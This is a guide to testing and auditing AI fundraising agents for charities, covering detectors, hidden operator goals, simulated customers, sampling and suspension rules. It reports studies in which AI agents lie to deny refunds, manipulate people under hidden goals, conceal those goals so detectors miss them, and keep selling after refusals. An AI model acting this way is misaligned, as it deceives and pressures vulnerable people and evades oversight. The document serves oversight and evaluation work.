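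The detectors missed exploitative pushes most often when they were aimed at people short of money, where a miss does the most harm. On the downloadable models, the best detector missed 28.6% of these pushes, but only 10.4% of those aimed at people who said money was no issue. The researchers suggest that this is because comforting and pressuring sentences use many of the same words. For example, either can begin with "I know money is tight."

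Exploitative replies will be rarer in practice than in a balanced test. When they made up 9.1% of the replies, a detector given both sides of the conversation found 67% of them, and about a third of its flags were wrong. Human reviewers should therefore read the flagged replies and a sample of the unflagged ones sent to people in difficulty.

A detector also did worse on a difficulty it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it on three of the four difficulties and tested it on the fourth, its score for ranking exploitative replies above others fell from 84 to 73, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. The four difficulties did not include bereavement or confusion, so a charity would have to collect its own examples of those.

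An operator has an advantage over an outsider in testing an agent because it knows what goal it gave the agent. The two models that labelled the original replies also knew the goal, and they checked each sentence separately. When both human annotators agreed on a reply, the models' shared verdict matched theirs 96% of the time. The annotators disagreed with each other on about one reply in six, so some cases are hard to judge. A sensible test is to tell two judge models from different developers the agent's goal, have them check every sentence, and send their disagreements to a person.

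### Why a hidden goal is hard to trace

An outside auditor may want to know whether an operator told its agent to push. A push alone doesn't prove this, because models with no goal pushed the same options in 13.9% of replies. Detectors trained on plain goals could usually tell pushes by models with a plain goal from pushes by models with none, scoring about 95 on the same 50-to-100 scale. When the operator had told the model to conceal its goal, the score fell to 61 for the downloadable models and 53 for the others. Two people who tried the same task on 50 concealed pushes were right 56% and 66% of the time.

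The detectors had evidently learned to recognise sales language, which a model avoids when it has to sound balanced. They did even worse, at 48, when the model was told to give only plain facts. Training on examples of concealed goals raised the score on unfamiliar models from 53 to 84, so the detectors' weakness was partly a lack of such examples. But an auditor can't collect examples of every way to hide a goal.

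Detectors identified exploitative pushes about as well when the model concealed its goal as when it didn't. A regulator could therefore establish from a transcript how an agent had treated someone, even without being able to prove what the operator wanted. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could make operators register their commercial goals, so that the goals could be checked easily rather than inferred. A charity that buys an agent can get the same benefit by requiring the vendor to provide the full system prompt, then running the tests with and without any goal in it.

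### Separating lies from mistakes

An agent that says something false may be lying to make a sale, or it may lack the correct information. The operator needs to know which, because better information will fix only the second problem. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a way to tell. The researchers wrote 112 customer-service cases about matters such as refunds, deposits and cancelled subscriptions. They first asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and continued only if it answered correctly. They then gave it a business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie, and let it talk to a simulated customer.

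Some of the 18 models rarely lied in that position, while others lied in several kinds of case. In 48 of the 112 cases the customer was owed nothing, which tested whether the model and the judge could recognise a justified refusal. A lie counted only if the judge quoted the false sentence.

A charity could copy this design. In the earlier example, a sponsor will pay £10,000 whatever anyone else gives. The tester first asks the agent, in a neutral setting, whether a donor's £20 makes the sponsor give more. If the agent says yes, it needs better facts. If it says no but later tells a donor that her £20 will be doubled, more facts won't help, and the operator should look at the agent's goal and training.

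### What manipulation does to people

These tests measure what an agent says. Experiments with people show why an operator can't judge an agent by its results or ratings instead.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people talk with an AI adviser about hypothetical choices involving purchases or emotional problems such as conflicts. One adviser tried to help, a second had a hidden objective of steering the person towards a worse option, and a third had the same kind of objective plus a set of psychological tactics.

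In the financial choices, the odds that someone rated the hidden option above the best one were 5.24 times as high with the second adviser as with the helpful one, and 7.96 times as high with the third. If 30% of people preferred the worse option after talking to the helpful adviser, the 5.24 figure would mean about 69% did after talking to the second. In the emotional choices, the odds were 5.52 times as high with the second adviser and 5.71 times as high with the third. The researchers found no clear evidence that the tactics made the third adviser more effective overall than the second. So deleting manipulative tactics from an agent's instructions isn't enough to make it safe if they still include a goal that conflicts with the person's interests.

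At least three quarters of each manipulative adviser's users still called it helpful. A satisfaction survey after each chat would have missed the problem almost entirely. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people may be more careful with their own money.

Akbulut and colleagues used decisions that participants believed were real. In the political part of the experiment, people could give some of their bonus to a non-profit. The researchers later told them that they had invented it. Of those who talked to the version told to manipulate, 14.7% donated, compared with 14.6% of those who talked to the version with only a hidden goal and 12.1% of those who read information cards.

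In the experiment, how often the model manipulated people did not reliably predict how successful it was. Appeals to guilt or fear even appeared to backfire, since people whose conversations contained them were less likely to change their minds or take the action the model promoted. This doesn't prove that guilt fails, because the model may have used it mainly on people who were already resisting. Older experiments suggest that guilt works rather well.

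An operator should set separate pass marks for what the agent says and for what people do afterwards. An agent that uses guilt fails even if it raises no extra money, because it makes refusing more unpleasant. An agent whose transcripts show no problems could still leave people confused about what they agreed to pay.

The results varied by topic and country too. Compared with reading the cards, talking to the AI noticeably raised investment but did not clearly raise spending on food supplements. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A vendor's test on American shoppers is weak evidence about British hospice donors. Google DeepMind (2026), which ran the study, adds that it measured what the model was capable of and did not test safeguards, so its rates are not a forecast for a finished product.

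### Why simulated customers mislead

Most operators will want an AI to play the customer, because it is cheap and can hold thousands of conversations overnight. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (June 2026) compared such simulators with real people, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most of these customers were parents seeking a partner for an adult child, and 793 of the customers paid.

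Chen took 374 of the conversations, stopped each at up to three points, and asked a model to write the customer's next message. A second model then classified both that message and the one the real customer had sent. Both messages replied to the same conversation, so any difference came from how the simulated and real customers behaved.

The simulator was fairly good at imitating people who eventually paid, but much worse at imitating people who didn't. Those customers resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones, and they seemed to be considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, the simulator had a parent ask how much it cost when the real parent had written "Busy".

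Testing on simulated customers makes pressure look more effective than it is. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated customers' messages. After a neutral question, the rates were close (3.5% and 4.7%). An operator that tested a pushy agent and a gentle one on simulated customers would probably conclude that pushing works and upsets few people.

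The gap between buyers and non-buyers was tiny early in a conversation and largest near the end. Simulators are therefore least reliable when people refuse and say goodbye, which is when a soliciting agent most needs testing.

When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored, curt or impatient, it became more resistant with everyone. The simulated customers then looked realistic on average, so an operator that checked only the average would think it had solved the problem. But the simulator now made eventual buyers too reluctant, and the gap between the two groups barely shrank.

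These findings come from one service in one country, where parents may refuse more indirectly than donors elsewhere. A model classified the messages, and no person checked its labels. But the result held with a simulator from a second developer and with a different model classifying the messages. Chen also cites a study of English-language customer service in which simulators were more cooperative than the 451 people they were compared with.

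Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated users, the version told to manipulate did so in 64.5% of its political replies, about twice its rate with people. The version given only a hidden goal did so in 22.3%, about two and a half times its rate with people. Simulated conversations are useful for finding faults quickly, but an operator shouldn't use them to estimate how often a fault will occur or how people will react.

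### Better test conversations

Scripted refusals avoid the simulator's tendency to cooperate because the tester decides in advance what the person says. The script might have someone ask a question, decline, and then decline again whatever the agent replies. Testers should cover every kind of answer, from "£20 is a lot" to "take me off your list", as well as silence, and word each one in many ways. A detector in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* scored 6 points lower when customers described their situation in wording it hadn't seen, and an agent that recognises "no thanks" may well miss "I'm alright, love". The operator should withhold some wordings from whoever adjusts the agent, so that the final test includes phrases the agent hasn't been adjusted to recognise.

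A script can't react to what the agent says, so if the agent asks a sensible question, the next scripted line may make no sense. This matters little when the operator is testing how the agent replies to a refusal, because only one response is acceptable.

To run replayed exits, the operator takes past chats in which people left, cuts each one at the person's last message, and has the new agent write the next reply. This borrows Chen's method but tests the agent instead of the customer. The agent has to respond to refusals as people really make them, half-finished and often polite. The operator should remove names and private details first, and should judge only that one reply, since nobody knows how the person would have answered it. A charity with no past chats could start with transcripts of telephone calls, if it has a lawful basis for using them.

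Human testers can react, but they need a real choice. Chen points out that someone paid to play a customer who books a flight never really decides against booking it. A charity should give each tester £10 to keep or donate, and let them leave at any time. The next day, it can ask them how much they gave, whether the gift is recurring, and whether anything made it hard to stop.

Testing an agent with ordinary people won't reveal every problem. The best human experiments provide little evidence about the people an operator should worry about most. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, for good ethical reasons, and Akbulut and colleagues left the exploitation of vulnerable people to future research.

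Testers with experience of vulnerability can fill part of this gap. They might include people who have been bereaved, have been in serious debt, or live with early dementia and have someone to support them. They often help most before any chat takes place, by explaining how they would actually mention a difficulty and which replies would feel like pressure. Someone who has been in debt may know that people say "I'll have to move some things around" long before they say "I can't afford it".

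The operator should bring in these testers only after the agent has passed the scripted tests, so that they aren't the first to find out if it is cruel. The operator should also pay them properly, return any money they give, let them stop without a reason, and offer support afterwards. It should never ask them to try a version designed to manipulate. Twenty people are too few to yield a reliable percentage, but one of them may notice a problem that 20,000 automated replies did not reveal.

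### A sample test plan

The plan below is for a fictional hospice's chat agent. The numbers and pass marks are illustrative, and a real operator would set its own before seeing any results.

| Test | What the hospice runs | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 20,000 replies covering five difficulties, with and without an income goal | Exploitative pushes in under 0.5% of replies to people in difficulty, and no more asks or larger amounts than for their matched pairs |
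| Scripted refusals | 1,000 conversations, including silence | No ask after any refusal, and one short farewell after at least 99% of goodbyes |
| Replayed exits | 300 real conversations | No reply that asks again or tries to delay the person |
| Honesty | 100 facts, each tested neutrally and then in 10 fundraising chats | No false claim about the agent's identity, the amount, repeat payments, deadlines or matched gifts |
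| Urgent cases | 200 mentions of suicide, abuse or fraud | The agent stops asking and alerts staff every time |
| Willing donors | 500 people who hesitate and then give, or who mention a difficulty and still want to give | The agent accepts at least 95% of the gifts |
| Human testers | 100 adults with £10 each | The next day, at least 95% know what they agreed to, and at least 95% say it was easy to leave |
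| Testers with experience of vulnerability | 20 people, who try the agent and review transcripts | No serious concern left unresolved |

The 20,000 replies allow 1,000 for each of the four groups in every matched pair. Javo cost $0.06 a chat, with about four agent messages in each. At that rate, the replies would cost roughly $300 to produce, not including the cost of judging them.

Some tests allow no failures because ordinary software can enforce the limit. If the ask counter lets even one request through after a refusal, it is faulty and the hospice should repair it before launch. Judging whether a sentence exploits somebody's grief is less exact, so the plan tolerates a few such sentences, but staff should still read each one and correct its cause. Even if the agent has no failures in 300 conversations, its true failure rate could still be about 1%.

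The test with willing donors shows whether the agent is too cautious. An agent that never asked for money, or that turned away anyone who mentioned a death, would pass every test of pressure, but it would also reject the woman who wants to give £3 to the food bank. If the agent fails this test, the hospice should make it less cautious and then repeat all the other tests, because the change may have made it somewhat more likely to pressure people.

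A voice agent needs more test pairs like those in Mangla's test, such as a calm "yes" and a tearful one. The hospice should test the complete system that donors will meet, including its filters and payment page. It should also run the matched pairs once with the filters off, to find out how much the agent depends on them.

The hospice has to repeat the whole test plan whenever it changes the system prompt or the developer replaces the underlying model. A newer model isn't necessarily safer. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, OpenAI's models pushed less with each generation, but the newest Gemini model had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain, well above the average for the downloadable models.

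## Auditing the agent in use

An agent can pass every test before launch and still treat donors badly a month later. People refuse in ways the testers never thought of, a vendor may edit the system prompt, and simulated conversations can't show how often a fault occurs in real use. The operator therefore has to keep checking the agent after launch, and so does a charity that hires another company to run it.

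### Which records to keep

The Fundraising Regulator asks charities to keep records, in proportion to the risk, of their checks on AI content and their decisions about it, so that they can justify themselves if someone complains. An AI agent that solicits people needs fuller records.

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| System prompt, model, filters and approved facts, with the date of every change | Whether the agent broke its instructions or followed bad ones |
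| Transcripts, and audio for calls | What the agent said, and how the person sounded |
| Every attempt at contact, including unanswered calls | How often one person heard from the operator |
| Asks, refusals and requests for no contact, with times | Whether the agent asked again |
| Flags and failed checks of understanding | Whether the agent eased off afterwards |
| Handovers, with waiting times and outcomes | Whether people reached someone who could help |
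| Payments, cancellations and refunds | Whether people kept the commitments they made |

Handover records need waiting times because the number of handovers offered can mislead. At Associated Community Services, the American telephone fundraising company that played recorded clips to donors, workers offered a manager when no clip answered a donor's question. According to the complaint by the FTC (2021) and state agencies, the company added a false warning that this could take two or three minutes. One of its managers wrote that the aim was to give people "an easy chance to hang up". A count of handovers offered would have made the company look generous, but a record of how many people hung up at that point would have revealed what the warning was for.

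Keeping all these records reduces people's privacy, but without transcripts a confused donor could not prove what the agent had told her. It is better to keep different records for different periods. An operator might delete a chat after three months if nobody paid, but keep one that led to a gift for two years, because evidence that a donor didn't understand often arrives late. Counts of asks and refusals contain few private details, so the operator can keep them longer. It has to keep a suppression entry indefinitely, or the agent could contact the person again.

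Removing names from transcripts protects privacy only partly. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking platform with customers' names replaced and phone numbers and locations deleted. But a donor who writes that her husband, the village postman, died in the hospice last week is easy to identify without her name. The operator should therefore limit who can read transcripts, log each time someone reads one, and tell people in its privacy notice that staff may read their conversations.

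### What call records revealed

Call records can prove harassment that no single transcript would show. The FTC's *Associated Community Services Call Volume Data by State* (2021) lists about 1.33 billion calls to 67 million telephone numbers between January 2016 and August 2019. The counts for individual numbers differ greatly from the average of 20 calls, or about one every ten weeks, a rate that plenty of charities would defend.

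| Pattern of calls | Telephone numbers affected |
|---|---|
| Two or more within an hour | 7,807,268 |
| More than 10 in a week | 1,318,870 |
| More than 100 in a year | 370,636 |

The complaint also alleges that the company called more than 5,000 numbers at least 500 times each. The FTC press release reverses these two figures. Only about one number in 180 received more than 100 calls in a year, so the average did not show how the company treated the people it treated worst. Each week, an operator should review a list of the people its agent contacts most before looking at the average.

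The company called on behalf of many non-profits, and when someone asked it to stop, it added them only to the do-not-call list of the non-profit it was calling for at the time. Each client would therefore have seen only part of the problem. A charity that hires a vendor should ask how often the vendor contacts each of the charity's donors for all clients combined. The vendor can give that total without naming the other charities.

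The company had this data all along, but it did not stop calling until September 2019, after 20 earlier enforcement actions. The settlement banned it from fundraising and from using its donor lists, and included a $110 million judgment, most of which the defendants could not pay.

### How many conversations to read

Suppose staff read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find none in which the agent asked again after a refusal. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.1%. The rule of three gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of conversations read. Finding none in 30,000 would lower the limit to 0.01%.

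A limit of 0.1% still allows for 1,000 people in a million conversations whom the agent pressed after they had refused. This limit holds only if reviewers notice every violation. If they notice only 80%, it rises to 0.125%, or 1,250 people.

The sample of transcripts has to include conversations that ended without a payment, since those contain most of the refusals. The auditor should choose the sample, because a vendor could leave out the bad transcripts. It is also worth picking some donors and reading everything the agent sent them over several months, because an eighth message in a month is harassment even if each message is polite.

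### Why vulnerable people need their own sample

If 5% of conversations involve a vulnerable person, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about 150 such conversations. Finding no violations in those 150 puts the upper limit on the violation rate for vulnerable people at 2%. In a million conversations, 50,000 would involve a vulnerable person, so even after an audit of 3,000 finds no violations, there could still be 1,000, all involving vulnerable people.

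To get the limit for vulnerable people down to 0.1%, staff would have to read 3,000 conversations with vulnerable people. A random sample would need about 60,000 conversations to include that many. Starting from the conversations the agent flagged is much quicker. With the detector in the earlier example, about 30% of flags are correct, so roughly 10,000 flagged conversations would include 3,000 with vulnerable people.

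The agent may have treated people more gently when the detector flagged their difficulty, so the people it missed are probably at greater risk. Staff can look for them among donors who cancelled early, gave twice in a day, agreed to everything or had a relative write in. These cases are too mixed to give a reliable percentage, but they are a good place to find faults.

An auditor who reads extra conversations from one group has to weight each group's violation rate by its share of all conversations. Suppose 13.5% of conversations have a flag and 1% of those contain a violation, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.135 × 1% + 0.865 × 0.1%, or about 0.22%. An auditor who read equal numbers from both groups and averaged the results without weighting would report 0.55%.

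### Screening every conversation with software

Software can check all million conversations, but the number it flags is not the number of violations. Let q be the share of conversations it flags and p the share that really contain a violation. Some flags are violations it caught, and others are false alarms:

> q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

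> p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the software flags 3% of conversations, catches 75% of violations (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of clean conversations (its specificity). Then p, the share of conversations that contain a violation, is 0.01 / 0.73, or about 1.4%. Of 100,000 conversations, about 1,370 contain a violation. The software catches about 1,030 of these, misses about 340, and also flags about 1,970 clean conversations.

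The result depends heavily on the specificity. At 97%, false alarms alone would account for the 3% flag rate, and p would be zero. At 96%, the formula gives a negative rate, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the screener is weak, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

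To measure the screener's accuracy, people have to label a set of conversations that it has also judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty from that set in the final estimate. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled cases give a range 10 percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to compare two chatbots, but it is far too wide for violations that occur about 1% of the time. In the fundraising example, even 1,000 labelled clean conversations and 100 labelled violations would leave a range of roughly 0.2% to 2.6%.

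The correction also has to use the screener's accuracy for each group, because a single correction for everyone can hide a higher violation rate among vulnerable people. Jiang and colleagues' best detector missed exploitative pressure most often when the customer was short of money. If a screener catches only 40% of violations against vulnerable people, the same 3% flag rate implies that 2.6% of their conversations contain one, nearly double the general figure.

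A screener can fail completely for more mundane reasons. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate flagged nothing in 100 simulated conversations, and no formula can correct a flag rate of zero. Human review confirmed 23 separate defects in those conversations, such as mishandled confirmations and items the customer hadn't ordered.

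The AI judge behind the gate had often flagged such problems. It noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the basket, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because none of the three categories on its form fitted. Nobody had connected the form to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the software crashed or broke a fixed rule. An operator can avoid this by giving the screener a category for each limit, such as "asked after a refusal", and sending every flag to a named person.

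The judge also did worst on faults that spanned several messages. This matters for fundraising because two asks may each be polite, but the second is a violation if the person said no to the first. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in an AI sales agent. In comparisons of single replies at 50 points in real conversations, the AI's reply beat the human seller's 19 times, lost 19 times and tied 12 times. But in 6 of 10 complete AI conversations, the agent kept selling after the customer had turned it down at least three times. The researchers had picked those ten for high engagement, so 60% is not a general rate. Even so, a screener should read the whole conversation and any earlier ones with the same person.

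In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would contain three or four violations. Reading that sample as well as the flagged conversations would show staff what the screener tends to miss. Reviewers make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues had second reviewers try to refute each of 147 suspected problems in another batch of the coffee agent's conversations, and only 85 were upheld.

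### Mystery shoppers

A mystery shopper can create situations that may rarely appear in transcripts, such as a donor asking for a human at 11pm. Fundraisers have used mystery shoppers for years. UK Fundraising's *How to monitor your telephone fundraising* (2016) advises charities to add staff to their call lists several times under invented names and have them answer in character. Its author invents pets when checking on animal charities.

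The same method works well for checking a suppression list. A charity could add 60 invented donors to its lists and have 20 decline a donation request, 20 ask for no more contact by telephone, and 20 reply by text with something less obvious, such as "leave me be". It would then wait three months to see which of them the agent contacts again. Other shoppers should make a small monthly gift, cancel it and ask for the money back. Any shopper who plans to mention suicide must warn the staff on duty beforehand so that nobody sends an ambulance.

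Under the Institute of Fundraising's *Mystery shopping terms of reference 2019* (2019), mystery shopping could lead to a penalty for a fundraising organisation on the balance of probabilities, without any photograph or recording, though the organisation could appeal. Disputes about an agent should be easier to settle because there is a transcript. Shoppers can prove that a fault exists, but they deliberately choose unusual situations, so their results don't show how often donors encounter it.

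### Asking people afterwards

A transcript also can't show whether someone is glad they gave. Staff can call donors a week later to check that they know the terms, which is as useful in auditing as in training. They can call again after three months to ask whether donors would make the same choice today. Staff must not ask for money on these calls, and anyone who regrets the payment should be able to cancel it during the call.

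Donors who don't answer can make an audit's results misleading. If staff call 400 donors, reach 240 and find that 228 of them know the terms, the result looks like 95%. But the true figure for all 400 could be anywhere from 57%, if none of the other 160 know the terms, to 97%, if they all do. The charity should report how many people it failed to reach and try to contact them another way, since those who avoid its calls may be the ones who felt pressured.

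The matchmaking study suggests what later checks can reveal. Chen and colleagues report that 50% of the successful sales conversations showed distrust after the purchase and 43% mentioned a refund. They don't state the number of conversations beside these figures, but the percentages fit the 30 they annotated in detail, which would mean 15 and 13 conversations. With so few, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds for distrust and from 27% to 61% for refunds.

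Human staff made those sales, so the figures are not direct evidence about AI agents. An AI model also did the annotation, and no person checked it. The study does support the more modest point that a sale can look successful on the day and turn out badly later. Some of the buyers were elderly parents who had made impulsive purchases late at night, so an auditor might compare cancellations by the hour of payment.

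The study also rated 60 conversations by human sellers on seven qualities and proposed giving more weight to the qualities associated with a sale. That makes sense for a sales manager, but an auditor who did the same would be measuring salesmanship. More encouragingly, sellers who paced the conversation well were more likely to make the sale. But willing buyers refuse less often, which gives sellers fewer chances to mishandle a refusal, so good pacing may not have caused the sales.

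### Why few complaints prove little

The Fundraising Regulator received 1,284 cases between September 2024 and August 2025, according to its *Casework Insights and Trends*. Many were outside its remit, and it counted 387 complaints within it. Repeated contact and misleading information led to 56 complaints each. Complaints about repeated contact had more than doubled, from 24 the year before. That rise is too large to be chance, although one large campaign could have caused it. Complaints about pressure to donate fell by 12.1%.

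These numbers are tiny for a whole country's fundraising, and they partly measure publicity. News of Olive Cooke's death brought the old Fundraising Standards Board about as many complaints in three weeks as its successor now receives in a year, although charities had not suddenly started behaving worse.

The national figures are also incomplete. The Fundraising Regulator has put a two-year pause on collecting complaints made directly to charities (*Annual report and accounts 2024-25*, 2026). Researchers are studying the complaints that charities receive between April 2026 and March 2027 (Herbert, *Building a better understanding of fundraising complaints*). Their report is due in mid-2027. Participation is voluntary (Herbert, *Improving our understanding of fundraising complaints*), so the charities with the most to hide may stay out.

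Associated Community Services ran one of the worst calling campaigns on record, yet it had a low complaint rate, as Green Spark Energy did with its avatar calls. In December 2015 it was making 1.75 million calls a day, and in February 2016 its compliance manager reported more than 2,000 complaints a day, a rate of roughly 0.1%.

The people an agent harms most may be the least likely to complain. Former callers at the company said that most donors they spoke to were elderly, and that older people more often mistook the recordings for a real conversation. Someone who doesn't know that a machine misled her won't complain about it. Others forget the gift, feel ashamed of it or don't know whom to tell. Suppose an agent presses 1,000 vulnerable people and one in 500 complains. The charity would receive two complaints, and only four if the agent pressed twice as many people.

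Complaints are still useful leads. If one donor objects to a sentence, staff can search every transcript for similar wording and find the people who received it but did not complain. The Fundraising Regulator did much the same on a smaller scale when it opened several investigations into how charities and agencies treated people in vulnerable circumstances. It found multiple breaches, often because nobody had recognised or responded to a donor's difficulty.

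### Who should audit, and what they need to see

The operator's own staff should do the weekly checks because they can fix faults soonest, but they should not report to whoever is responsible for income. The compliance officer at Associated Community Services wrote in 2013 that senior managers resisted oversight of their scripts and that one of the company's heads "has never had my back on this". In a charity, the results should go straight to the trustees.

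A charity that hires a vendor has to check the vendor's work as well. According to the Fundraising Regulator (2024), a professional fundraiser must let the charity inspect its books, documents and records about that charity on request. An AI vendor may not count as a professional fundraiser, so the contract should give the charity the same right and specify that it covers transcripts and system prompts. The Fundraising Regulator lets the charity decide how often to monitor, based on its assessment of the risk. Weekly checks would be reasonable for a new agent that telephones elderly donors.

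Once a year, or after a serious failure, somebody independent should repeat the work. That auditor needs:

- every version of the system prompt, and a description of what the training rewarded;
- the full list of conversations, from which to draw a sample;
- contact and payment records linked by a code for each person;
- a working copy of the agent, to run matched pairs with and without the income goal.

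The auditor rarely needs donors' names or access to the internal workings of the agent's model. Any AI model that helps with the screening should come from a different developer than the agent, since models may rate their own writing more highly.

A charity with an AI agent could let the public see more of its audits by stating in its annual report how many conversations it reviewed and how many violations it found. Charities in England and Wales with an income above £1 million must already state in their annual reports how they monitor outside fundraisers, how many complaints they receive and how they protect vulnerable people. Civil Society's *Most charities now fully comply with rules on fundraising reporting, regulator finds* reports that most of a sample of 202 now comply fully.

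### Should operators register their sales goals?

The register of commercial goals that Jiang and colleagues proposed would let an auditor compare what an operator declared with what its agent does.

An obvious weakness of a register is that operators would write bland entries. "To raise money for the hospice" is true of every hospice and doesn't show whether the agent pressures people. A register would also miss goals that came from training and never appeared in a prompt. Small charities would have another form to fill in, and businesses would object to showing competitors their sales strategy.

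A useful register would therefore be confidential and record details such as income targets, the amounts the agent suggests, how many times it may ask and whether the vendor earns more when donors give more. It could also hold a digital fingerprint of each system prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The operator would keep the prompt private, but after a complaint it could not pass off a gentler version as the one it had used. Platforms that host thousands of agents could run such a register fairly cheaply. For a single charity with one agent, a dated file that the auditor can open serves the same purpose.

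### When to suspend the agent

The operator should decide before launch which findings will stop the agent, because during a Christmas appeal someone will argue that the campaign can't be interrupted. When choosing between two versions of their sales agent, Chen and colleagues rejected the one with the higher quality score because it failed a single safety case, which involved recognising a soft refusal. The operator should set similarly strict rules for a live agent.

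| Finding | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The agent contacts someone on the suppression list, or asks again after a clear refusal | Stop all asks |
| It denies being an AI, or invents a deadline or a matched gift | Stop all asks |
| It sets up a payment without confirming the terms | Close the payment page |
| It fails to alert staff to a risk of suicide | Switch it off unless staff can watch every conversation |
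| Transcripts or contact records are missing | Stop all asks until recording works |

One confirmed case is enough for any of these. Less clear-cut faults, such as a sentence that uses someone's grief to persuade them, need a numerical trigger. If the operator accepts such faults in 0.1% of conversations and reads 500 random conversations a week, it would expect to find one every two weeks. Three or more in a single week would happen by chance only about once in 70 weeks. At a fault rate of 1%, it would happen in about 87% of weeks. Three in a week is therefore a sensible trigger, with a separate, stricter one for the sample of vulnerable people.

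The person on duty must be able to suspend the agent without asking the head of fundraising. A suspension costs the charity money, which matters during a flood appeal, but an ordinary donation page can keep accepting gifts, and the agent can often keep answering questions. People must still be able to cancel payments and opt out during a suspension, since it is meant to protect donors.

Staff then search the records for everyone the fault affected, offer refunds where people did not understand what they agreed to, and repeat the pre-launch tests. A British charity should also consider reporting itself to the Fundraising Regulator, which received 19 such reports in 2024–25. None led to a formal investigation, mostly because the organisations had already taken reasonable steps. When the agent goes back into use, it should handle perhaps 5% of conversations for the first week, and staff should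 read every conversation it handles.
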